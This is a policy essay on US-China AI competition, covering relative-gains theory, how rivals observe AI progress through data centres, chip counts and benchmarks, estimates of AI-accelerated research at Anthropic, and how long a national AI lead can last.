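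| How decisive an advantage is (*m*) | B's chance of winning | What B expects from a war | B prefers a world without AI if the chance of war exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 108 | never |
| 2 | 40% | 96 | 68% |
| 5 | 27% | 64 | 18% |

B's preferences are the same in every row. When *m* is 1, B should welcome the AI boom even if it expects a war. When *m* is 5, an 18 per cent chance of war is enough to make B wish neither country had AI. The calculation leaves out the destruction a war would cause and the cost of arming for it, so the exact percentages mean little. But it suggests that two governments could reasonably disagree about whether the same growth figures are bad news, because they disagree about how likely war is or how much an AI advantage would help in one. Between nuclear powers, the advantage may help very little, as Fearon argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues.

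Unequal gains can also be evened out. If A handed over 12 of its 132, each country would have 120, so the balance would be where it started and both would be richer. A gap therefore blocks cooperation between two states only if they can't split the gains in a way that preserves the balance, and the state that gains more can't convincingly promise not to exploit its advantage later. Grieco thought it implausible that states would routinely even things out like this, and it is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing doing so over AI.

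In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) found that concern for relative gains can seriously impede cooperation between two states but matters much less among several. If B turns down a profitable deal with A, it may protect its position against A, but it falls behind every other country that takes the deal. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other reasons to care about relative gains. Snidal answered with a further proof that did not depend on the assumptions Grieco disliked.

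AI falls between Snidal's two cases. The United States and China are well ahead of everyone else in building the most capable models, so their rivalry resembles a contest between two states. But dozens of countries buy and use AI, and a state that refused a useful tool because its rival had made it would lose ground to all of them.

### Who has a reason to refuse?

This debate was about whether states will agree to cooperate. A country can build AI at home without its rival's agreement, so B cannot choose to go back to a world where both countries have 100. More realistically, B can choose whether to use what A invents, and A can choose whether to let it.

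Suppose that without trade, AI would raise country A's income to 130 and leave country B's at 100, and that trade in AI would bring them to 132 and 108. B's share of their combined income would be 43 per cent without the trade and 45 per cent with it. The trade makes B better off in both income and share, while A has to weigh an extra 2 of income against a slightly smaller lead.

Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin (2022), in *Prudence versus Predation and the Gains from Trade?*, find the same asymmetry in a formal model. Two countries trade, save and arm today, knowing they may fight later. Trade always raises both countries' current incomes, but the smaller country gains more relative to its size and spends a larger share of its gain on arms. If the difference in wealth is big enough, the larger country prefers not to trade, and a higher risk of conflict generally makes it more likely to refuse.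 American controls on selling advanced chips to China fit this pattern better than they fit any Chinese worry about taking American technology.

The historical evidence on how often governments act on such fears is mixed. As Garfinkel and colleagues recount, London banks financed the German industrial growth that paid for Germany's naval build-up, while British shipbuilders relied on German sheet metal. Britain was explicitly preparing for a possible war by 1912, yet its trade with Germany grew by 10 per cent between 1912 and 1913. The United States did restrict trade with Japan before Pearl Harbor, at a time when Japan imported 90 per cent of its petroleum and got about two thirds of those imports from America.

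Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, studied the same two rivalries and concluded that relative economic gains matter little when there are several great powers. He thought earlier studies had exaggerated their importance by confusing policies meant to protect security with policies meant to protect prosperity. Garfinkel and colleagues put more weight on Japan's dependence on supplies that Washington could cut off. If they are right, a country that is behind in AI should worry about depending on a supplier who may stop selling, rather than about the supplier getting rich.

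### What reaches a rival

Falling prices are the clearest sign that the benefits of AI spread. In November 2022, using a model that matched GPT-3.5, the system behind the original ChatGPT, on a standard test of general knowledge cost $20 per million tokens (pieces of text usually shorter than a word). By October 2024 it cost 7 cents, according to the 2025 edition of Stanford University's *AI Index*. In a March 2025 study of several tests, the research group Epoch AI found that the price of a fixed level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the level.

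When AI developers cut their prices, any customer who can buy from them benefits, but customers in a rival country may not be able to. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so Chinese users officially get no benefit from those companies' price cuts. Chinese users gain more from published research and from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Chinese and American companies have benefited from each other's AI models. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step, under a licence that lets anyone use or modify it. DeepSeek also released smaller versions, some of which it built on Llama, a family of models that the American company Meta had made available for download. Within two weeks, Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 to their cloud customers.

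Scientific tools can spread even further. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists otherwise work out through slow experiments. Its database of more than 200 million predictions is free, and a Chinese biologist can use it without leaving less for an American one. The company said in late 2025 that over three million researchers in more than 190 countries had used AlphaFold.

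The countries that use AI most are not always the ones that build it. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that 64 per cent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates had used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United States ranked 24th, at about 28 per cent. These figures come from Microsoft's own usage data, adjusted for differences between countries, and they don't measure how much people benefit from using AI.

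AI has measurably raised productivity in some jobs, but unevenly. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents working for an American software company. An assistant built on an OpenAI model raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15 per cent on average, and by considerably more for novices. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, so an American model raised the output of Filipino workers, though an American company probably kept much of the value.

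Other studies found smaller gains or none. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots saved users about 3 per cent of their working time, with no detectable effect on earnings or hours. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI. In February 2026 it reported that later data pointed towards a speed-up, but it did not trust the estimate, partly because some programmers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI.

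None of these studies measures the gain to a strategic rival, which would mostly come from models that its own companies run. They do support the weaker claim that a country can benefit from AI it did not invent, and that the size of the benefit depends a great deal on who uses the AI and for what.

### Ding on invention and adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the adoption of new technology has decided the economic contests between great powers. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which spread across most of an economy and keep improving as they do. These technologies take decades to raise productivity, because firms have to reorganise their work around them and train people to use them. Ding therefore thinks the country that spreads such a technology most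 widely pulls ahead, whereas a common theory holds that a country rises by inventing the key technology of its age and dominating the new industry around it.

Ding tests the idea on three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and standardised parts through American manufacturing, helped by schools that trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan captured much of the world market for consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Instead, the United States kept its lead as computers spread through the rest of its economy, which Ding attributes mainly to its larger supply of computer engineers and software developers.

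If the same is true of AI, a rival loses little by being second to invent something, provided it can get the technology and use it. China's government seems to take adoption seriously. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027. Ding has argued that China has been weaker at spreading new technology than at inventing it, so meeting this target may be harder than building a good model.

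Ding's theory makes an AI lead look even less like seized land, because a country adopts AI mostly through its own schools and firms. The United States overtook Britain without taking its machine tools, and British incomes kept rising during that time. But Britain lost its position as the leading economy, so a country can fall behind in power because its rival used a shared technology better.

One reason for caution is that Ding's evidence is a handful of historical cases in which many other things changed too. AI might also spread faster than electricity did if it can do some of the work of adoption itself, for instance by rewriting a firm's old software. If the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues worry about were possible, the inventor might gain a great deal before anyone else could adopt the technology.

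### What one side can only gain at the other's expense

Some goods are positional, meaning that their value depends on how much one side has compared with the other. AI affects several of these.

Military strength is the most important case in which one country's gain from AI can be another's loss. If AI makes country B's air defences 8 per cent better and country A's missiles 32 per cent better, B may be less safe even though its forces have improved. B can lose out even without a war. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, models two states whose arms also influence how they settle their other disputes, so a weaker B might have to concede more over fishing rights or tariffs. Both countries can also end up worse off. If each spends another 10 units on military AI and the military balance doesn't change, each has 10 fewer for everything else.

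In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. A model that plans deliveries for a supermarket may be able to plan them for an army. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make the two uses distinguishable, for example through verifiable watermarks or separate hardware for military systems. Until something like that exists, B cannot easily tell which part of A's growth it should welcome.

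An intelligence agency that finds an unknown flaw in a widely used program can use it to break into a rival's computers, but the flaw loses most of its value once the rival fixes it. If the agency reports the flaw instead, the repair can protect both countries. In August 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA finished a competition for AI systems that find and repair flaws without human help. Besides the flaws the organisers had planted, the finalists found 18 real ones in widely used open-source software, and the teams agreed to publish their tools. Whether one country's gain in finding flaws comes at another's expense therefore depends on whether it reports them.

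Advanced chips are scarce enough that one buyer's order can delay another's. Late in 2025, as manufacturers gave priority to memory for AI data centres, ordinary memory became much more expensive around the world. In December, the American memory maker Micron announced that it would close its consumer brand to free up supply for larger customers. Competition for chips is zero-sum in a given year, but manufacturers respond to high prices by building more factories, so total supply grows.

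A data centre in Texas may raise its neighbours' electricity bills, but it takes no power from China, which has its own grid. In power supply, American and Chinese builders compete only for what they buy on the world market, such as large gas turbines, which few companies make and which buyers now have to order years in advance.

Market share is zero-sum, since shares always add up to 100 per cent, but sales are not. If the world market for AI doubles from 100 to 200 while B's share slips from 50 to 45 per cent, B's sales rise from 50 to 90. Share matters more where it lets a company or country set a standard. Many AI developers write their programs for CUDA, the software that runs Nvidia's chips, which makes it expensive for them to switch to another maker's chips. The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 proposed exporting whole packages of American chips, models and software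 to allies, partly to keep them from becoming dependent on rivals. China would find it harder to sell to a country that had committed to such a package, but that country could still switch, and its business never belonged to China in the way that territory does.

When country A takes a district from country B, B is worse off and can no longer hold that district itself. The goods at stake in AI mostly don't combine these two properties. A military lead can leave B much less safe, but A does not get it by taking anything that B had. Scarce chips are exclusive in the way land is, because two countries cannot install the same chip, and so to some extent is a standard that customers find hard to leave. The income from AI, which is probably the largest part in money, has neither property. Buying up scarce chips is the closest that building AI comes to seizing a district, but even then B loses only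 its place in a queue that may be shorter in a few years.

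## Can a rival see an AI lead grow and tell how large it is?

When a state moves a border fence, both sides can see where it is and measure how far it has moved, even if they disagree about whether the land matters. AI capability is much harder to observe. A rival can see buildings, power lines and some of the trade in chips. But the rest of what matters is in developers' datasets, unpublished code and private computing clusters, as the political scientist Sarah Kreps points out in her volume with colleagues, and in the skills of their staff. A rival can therefore usually tell that a builder is investing heavily in AI, but can only guess how far ahead the builder is.

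This is a problem for MAIM, because states can't sabotage a dangerous project unless they spot it in time. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that they will:

- Compute, chips and data centres, which are the easiest things to watch, may be poor guides to progress towards superintelligence.
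- Progress may come in bursts that are too fast for spies and analysts to follow.
- Many laboratories and sites do the work, so there is a lot to watch.
- Spying on a rival's progress looks much like stealing its secrets, so the watching may itself increase tension.

### Data centres and the power they use

Large data centres are hard to hide. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a big site needs rows of cooling equipment that show up in satellite images. Epoch AI combines these images with building permits and company announcements to estimate how much power the largest sites can draw. Permits alone can mislead. In Memphis in 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI applied for a permit for 15 gas turbines to power its data centre. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, photographed 35 from the air, and thermal images showed that nearly all of them were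 hot. A superpower can gather the same kind of evidence.

Data centres are more visible than many military programmes. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly ran a huge programme to make them, partly under the cover of a civilian drug organisation. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its scientists defected in 1989. The US Air Force flew the F-117 stealth aircraft for seven years before the Pentagon acknowledged its existence. American AI companies, by contrast, usually announce their data centres before building them, and US permits are often public. China's records are harder for outsiders to get, so Washington has to rely more on satellites and spies.

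Estimating capability from power is much harder. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws about 2 kilowatts, a site that draws 1,000 megawatts could hold about 500,000 chips. But their computing power depends on the type of chip. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that a new Huawei system needed 2.3 times as much power as Nvidia's equivalent for the same computing. A Chinese site could therefore have less than half the compute of an American one that looked identical from space.

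Satellites also can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. That is partly why Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections. Arnold doubts that either government would tell the two kinds of site apart accurately and in time.

### Chip counts

Counting chips removes the guesswork about power, but it is easier to do for the United States than for China. Nvidia publishes its sales every quarter, and its largest American customers publish their spending. The US government knows which chips it has licensed for export to China, but not how many have arrived without a licence. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which a count of chips inside China would miss.

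Officials can count a rival's chips accurately and still misjudge its progress. Arnold imagines American officials who notice that China is stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is pulling ahead quickly, when it is actually preparing a national cloud-computing service. He calls this a false positive, and it could lead to needless sabotage and retaliation. In a false negative, American spies might miss a powerful new way of designing AI models, and China could reach superintelligence before the United States reacted.

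His real example is R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with far less infrastructure than American companies used for their leading models, and partly credited better algorithms. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Arnold quotes a report in *The Cipher Brief*, a national security publication, that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed to be surprised. He concludes that governments should also track algorithms, model designs, efficient use of data, talent and energy.

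R1 is good evidence that chip counts can mislead, but poor evidence that a company can hide its progress. In a technical report published in December 2024, DeepSeek had said that it used 2,048 chips in the main training run of V3, the model on which it built R1. Alexandr Wang, who later co-wrote the MAIM proposal, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which it could not discuss because of American export controls. Both figures could be right, since the first was for one training run and the second was for everything the company had. But a government would worry much more about a company that could match American models with 2,048 chips than about one that needed 50,000.

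### Published test scores

Test scores measure capability more directly. One of the best-known series is METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR gives AI systems more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the system will succeed half the time.

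METR is running out of tasks hard enough to test the strongest models. Since May 2026 it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set. It estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR (2026) found in March that the results now depend more on how its researchers analyse them. When they corrected one modelling mistake, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20 per cent, while older models' horizons changed less. The measurements are therefore least reliable for the strongest systems, which matter most to a rival.

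A good score in software is also weak evidence about other abilities. METR (2026) reported in January that time horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that require operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. A country could lead in programming and still be behind in an ability its armed forces need more.

Published scores mostly describe models that the public can use, and METR does not test all of those. Companies also have stronger models that they haven't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Earlier that year METR tested the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but its *Progress Report* (2026) describes this as "unprecedented access", and a hostile government would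 need spies to get anything similar.

### How much of the research AI does

Rivals who fear an intelligence recursion need to know, above all, how much AI is speeding up AI research. Public tests can't show this, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges, because the evidence is inside the companies.

Anthropic has published estimates of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the figure for August 2026, which Anthropic had put at under 1 per cent for February. If the estimates are right, Claude's role grew sharply in six months, though people still supervised the work. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and outsiders can't repeat them because they don't have the records. Leading a quarter of the work also doesn't mean that research goes a quarter faster.

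METR published more evidence on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers had studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed around 15 Anthropic staff. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The researchers thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. They would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

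If a rival kept improving at the old rate, the builder's lead would grow over a year by about 4 months if the builder had sped up 1.3 times, 12 months if it had doubled its speed, and 24 months if it had tripled it. METR could not narrow the range further even with Anthropic's cooperation, so a foreign intelligence service would probably do worse.

METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, so a government that watched only Anthropic's data centres and chips could easily have missed it. This supports Arnold's argument that data centres and chips are poor guides to progress. Public test scores would have helped only a little. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could see one jump in the spring of 2026 and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The speed-up becomes clear once unreleased models are included.

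Anthropic's employees don't have a precise answer either. Those who used its best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. But METR (2026) argued in May that an earlier staff survey at Anthropic was little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. METR's trials with programmers have also become less useful, because many programmers now run several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long each task takes (METR, 2026).

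The public saw only part of METR's evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made the work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

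Anthropic had also been less certain in private than in public. In its public risk report in August, it said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of 2, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the company had exceeded that. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A rival relying on the public report would have underestimated the chance that the speed-up was already that large.

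### Missing a lead, or imagining one

METR's assessment at Anthropic ran from mid-August to late October, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and Anthropic finished training at least one more model during that time. At that pace, an intelligence estimate could be out of date before it reached a president. Arnold worries about something much faster, a breakthrough that a laboratory deploys before its rivals clearly understand it, but current evidence doesn't show anything that sudden.

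The number of laboratories makes it harder to track a rival's progress. Arnold counts at least a dozen in the United States that develop frontier models. He thinks China has the easier task for now, because security at American laboratories is so poor, while Chinese companies have close ties to a state that watches its own people closely. The United States can, however, examine the models that Chinese companies release openly. Arnold also expects governments to spread false information that understates their progress, to avoid sabotage.

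A government might instead exaggerate its lead. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet long-range missiles, and many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" favouring Moscow. By 1961 satellite photographs had helped to show that the Soviet Union had only a handful and that the United States was ahead. The Americans reacted to the supposed gap by building more missiles, not by attacking. In 2003, however, the United States invaded Iraq largely over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both do, so the missile gap is probably the better guide to how either would respond to an imagined AI lead.

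Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period of ambiguity before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. She starts from the security dilemma, the political scientist Robert Jervis's idea that what one state does to protect itself can make others feel less safe. If governments can't tell whether a new capability is defensive, they assume the worst, and they may prefer to strike now rather than face a stronger enemy later. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply unsure about each other. She concludes that reaching AGI faster could be safer, as long as others can follow the progress. AGI might then help leaders predict how an adversary would react in a crisis.

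Kreps's argument depends heavily on her assumption of "a moderate level of transparency", in which governments and competing companies can see test results, the scale of training and other signs of capability. Large data centres in the United States are roughly this visible, but unreleased models and the speed of research inside a company are much less so. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's findings, that they could help others go faster, applies at least as strongly to a rival state. Kreps recognises that a country that opens up while its rival stays secret may put itself at a disadvantage. Without this transparency, a faster race would shorten the ambiguous period but also leave governments less time to correct their mistakes.

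Karl Mueller, who treats leaders' beliefs about AI as more important than its actual state, expects that outsiders will struggle to monitor progress towards AGI precisely. He fears an attack on a rival's "real or imagined progress". Beliefs can also make a government calmer. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy them, or might doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

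### What this does to salami tactics

Salami tactics depend on a rival that sees each step and judges its size correctly. In the earlier example of Maass's model, retaliation costs 10 and has an even chance of success, so the rival should fight if its present and future losses add up to more than 20. With AI, the rival has to estimate those losses from the evidence described above.

| Illustrative case | Actual loss | Loss the rival believes in | What the rival does | What it would do if it knew |
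|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land slice in plain view | 5 | 5 | Accepts | Accepts |
| AI gain it underestimates | 30 | 5 | Accepts | Fights |
| AI gain it exaggerates | 5 | 30 | Fights | Accepts |

Both mistakes are possible, but one is more likely than the other to change what a rival does. Openly striking the United States or China would do the attacker far more harm than 10 on this scale, so a government would have to overestimate the threat enormously before it attacked. Covert sabotage would do the attacker less harm, so mistaken fears could more easily lead to that.

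In the second row of the table, the rival accepts the builder's large gain because it doesn't know how large the gain is. One large step would have worked just as well as small ones if the builder had kept it equally secret.

A state using salami tactics on land can also choose the size of each slice, because it knows where the fence was and where it will go. An AI builder can choose how many chips to buy, but it can't know in advance how much capability they will yield. Even afterwards, Anthropic wasn't sure whether AI had doubled the company's own speed. A government that can't measure its own gains would find it hard to keep them just below the level that provokes a rival.

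Secrecy can make gradual progress look sudden. If a company trains three models, each somewhat better than the last, and releases only the third, outsiders see one big jump. A state trying to avoid alarm would do better to release every model as soon as it is finished.

A rival that retaliates also has trouble measuring the effect. After the Stuxnet computer worm attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, international inspectors' counts showed that Iran had taken about 1,000 centrifuges out of service. No inspectors count what a company loses when someone corrupts a training run. If the company then releases a disappointing model, the saboteur may not know whether the sabotage worked, the company had a bad year, or it has a better model that it hasn't released.

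## Does an AI lead, once gained, stay gained?

Salami tactics work only if small gains accumulate. A state that takes ten districts and then stops still holds ten districts. An AI lead, however, is a margin over a rival that is also improving, so a developer that stops advancing soon loses its lead, even though it keeps everything it has built.

Suppose a builder makes one advance a month, each worth 2, like the slices in the earlier example, and its rival matches each advance after four months. After twenty months the builder has made advances worth 40, but the rival has matched the first sixteen, so the lead is four advances, worth 8. It would still be 8 after two hundred months. In the earlier example the rival would fight over losses of more than 20, and this lead never gets that large. It would pass 20 only if the rival took more than ten months to match each advance.

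### Running to stay ahead

The builder also has to keep growing as fast as its rival. Researchers often measure growth in effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips. A company that learns to train the same model with half the computing power has doubled its effective compute.

Suppose both countries double their effective compute every four months, and the rival is one doubling behind. The builder then has 2 units to the rival's 1, and the rival needs four months to reach the builder's current level. The table shows the position a year later if the rival keeps its pace and the builder does one of four things.

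| What the builder does | Builder's compute | Rival's compute | Builder's advantage | Time the rival needs to reach the builder's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling every 4 months | 16 | 8 | 2 times | 4 months |
| Speeds up to doubling every 3 months | 32 | 8 | 4 times | 8 months |
| Slows to doubling every 6 months | 8 | 8 | none | none |
| Stops | 2 | 8 | the rival is 4 times ahead | the rival caught up after 4 months |

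An AI builder that slows down can lose its whole lead in a year, even if its compute quadruples in that time, whereas an army that slows down keeps the land it has taken and just gains new land more slowly. The builder's lead grows only while it improves faster than its rival.

The table probably overstates how much a builder loses by stopping. Some of a rival's speed comes from copying the leader, and once it caught up, it would have nobody left to copy. The rival might take longer than four months to close the gap, and longer still to build a lead.

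### How far behind is China?

Researchers usually measure the gap by how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's best model today. Epoch AI has estimated this gap between China and the United States, and separately between open-weight and closed models. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested individual Chinese models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* covers hacking skills, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer estimates.

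| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, general ability, 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, general ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | The same, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability, April 2026 | About 8 months |
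| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The first row is the only direct estimate of the gap between the two countries over several years. Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one index. For each day, it measured how long it had been since the best American model was no more than one point ahead of that day's best Chinese model. The longest gap, 14 months, ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

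The gap between open-weight and closed models is different from the gap between China and the United States, although Epoch AI notes that the two look much alike because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. American and French companies have released open-weight models too, and some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed. If an American company released the weights of its best model, the open-weight gap would vanish, but Chinese companies would be no better at building such a model. The open-weight gap would also grow if Chinese companies stopped releasing their weights, even if China fell no further behind.

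The rules for deciding when a model has caught up also differ, which may explain much of the difference between the estimates of three months and seven. In its 2026 open-weight study, Epoch AI allowed for uncertainty in the scores by recalculating them many times from random samples of the results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of those recalculations. When it required the open model to have a strictly higher score, the estimated gap rose from four months to six.

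AISI's estimate also depends on the test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the simulated attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and, even when new, not the best model at hacking, so its gap on that test was longer than the range in the table. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months. It warns against drawing conclusions about abilities other than hacking.

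Most of these figures are probably too low. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that such tests understate the open-weight gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this. On a widely used public test of software engineering, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81. On a test that CAISI wrote and kept private, they scored 42 and 78.

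Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, had similarly mixed results. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when AISI and CAISI jointly tested its hacking skills, the leading American models were far ahead.

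Even if the true gap is closer to a year than to six months, it has not accumulated the way territory does. Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. If each year's progress had added to a permanent lead, China would now be years behind, but the gap was shorter at the end of 2025 than in early 2024.

### What wears a lead down

Rivals learn a great deal just from seeing that something works. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), after OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months, some with several times less compute. A small team of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 from limited public information within seven months of its release. Knowledge also spreads when researchers publish papers, talk to friends at other companies, and change jobs.

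Copying has limits. A company that understood a new method on the day its rival released it would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. Copying also helps American companies, which read Chinese papers and can study China's open-weight models. Staff movement probably helps the leaders more than it hurts them. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for prices, and Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay. Epoch AI thinks a weaker company gains most from distillation, or training its model on a stronger model's answers, which may cut the compute it needs several times over.

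An advantage in chips also fades, because newer chips do more. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, does about three times as many calculations a second as its A100 of 2020 in a number format commonly used for training, and draws less than twice the power. The old chips still work, but a rival that buys later gets more for its money. Rapid growth in purchases also erodes a lead. If a country's purchases of computing power double every year, about half of everything it has ever bought is less than a year old, so a head start from five years ago counts for little against a rival that can buy as much this year.

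### What keeps a lead in place

China cannot buy as much compute as the United States this year, which is the main reason the American lead has lasted. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A company with more compute can train larger models and serve more customers. It can also run more experiments, which use most of AI companies' compute, so it tends to find new methods sooner.

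In the illustrative model, a tenfold disadvantage would put a rival about 13 months behind, because tenfold growth takes a little over three doublings of four months each. The measured gap of about seven months corresponds to a three- to fourfold disadvantage. The comparison is rough, because the four-month doubling time is an assumption and spending differs from effective compute. But it agrees with Epoch AI's guess that distillation narrows the gap severalfold without closing it.

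The American advantage in compute depends partly on export controls and on the companies that make advanced chips. Epoch AI thinks the gap with China is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because the controls hold China back and China needs time to expand its own chip production. Tang Jie of Z.ai has suggested that the gap may be widening. Epoch AI is much less sure about the longer run. Such a lead resembles a blockade more than an occupied district, because it lasts only as long as Washington keeps restricting sales and China can't make good substitutes.

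Secrecy also helps preserve a lead. A rival cannot train on the answers of a model it can't use, so companies that keep their strongest models to themselves, or sell them only to chosen customers, are harder to follow. AISI observed some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It says its measured gap of four to seven months does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

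### Could a short lead become a lasting one?

All of this describes AI research that people mostly direct, but Hendrycks and Khoja think a lead would behave differently once AI systems did the research themselves. Two critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, had doubted that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country that fully automated its research could scale it up enough to leave its rivals far behind. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI systems can eventually help to build better ones.

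In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney argues that getting to superintelligence a week before China would not by itself make the United States supreme, because supremacy depends on the size of the gap in capability. A small lead could grow quickly once one side had automated its research. But if progress were fairly slow, or if China could keep stealing models, a large gap might never open.

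Suppose we change the earlier model so that AI starts to speed up research once a country reaches the builder's present level, and its effective compute then doubles every two months instead of every four. The builder speeds up today, and the rival speeds up four months later, when it reaches the same level. By then the builder has four times the rival's effective compute, up from twice, and the ratio stays at four. Yet the rival is still four months behind, because it follows the same path as the builder.

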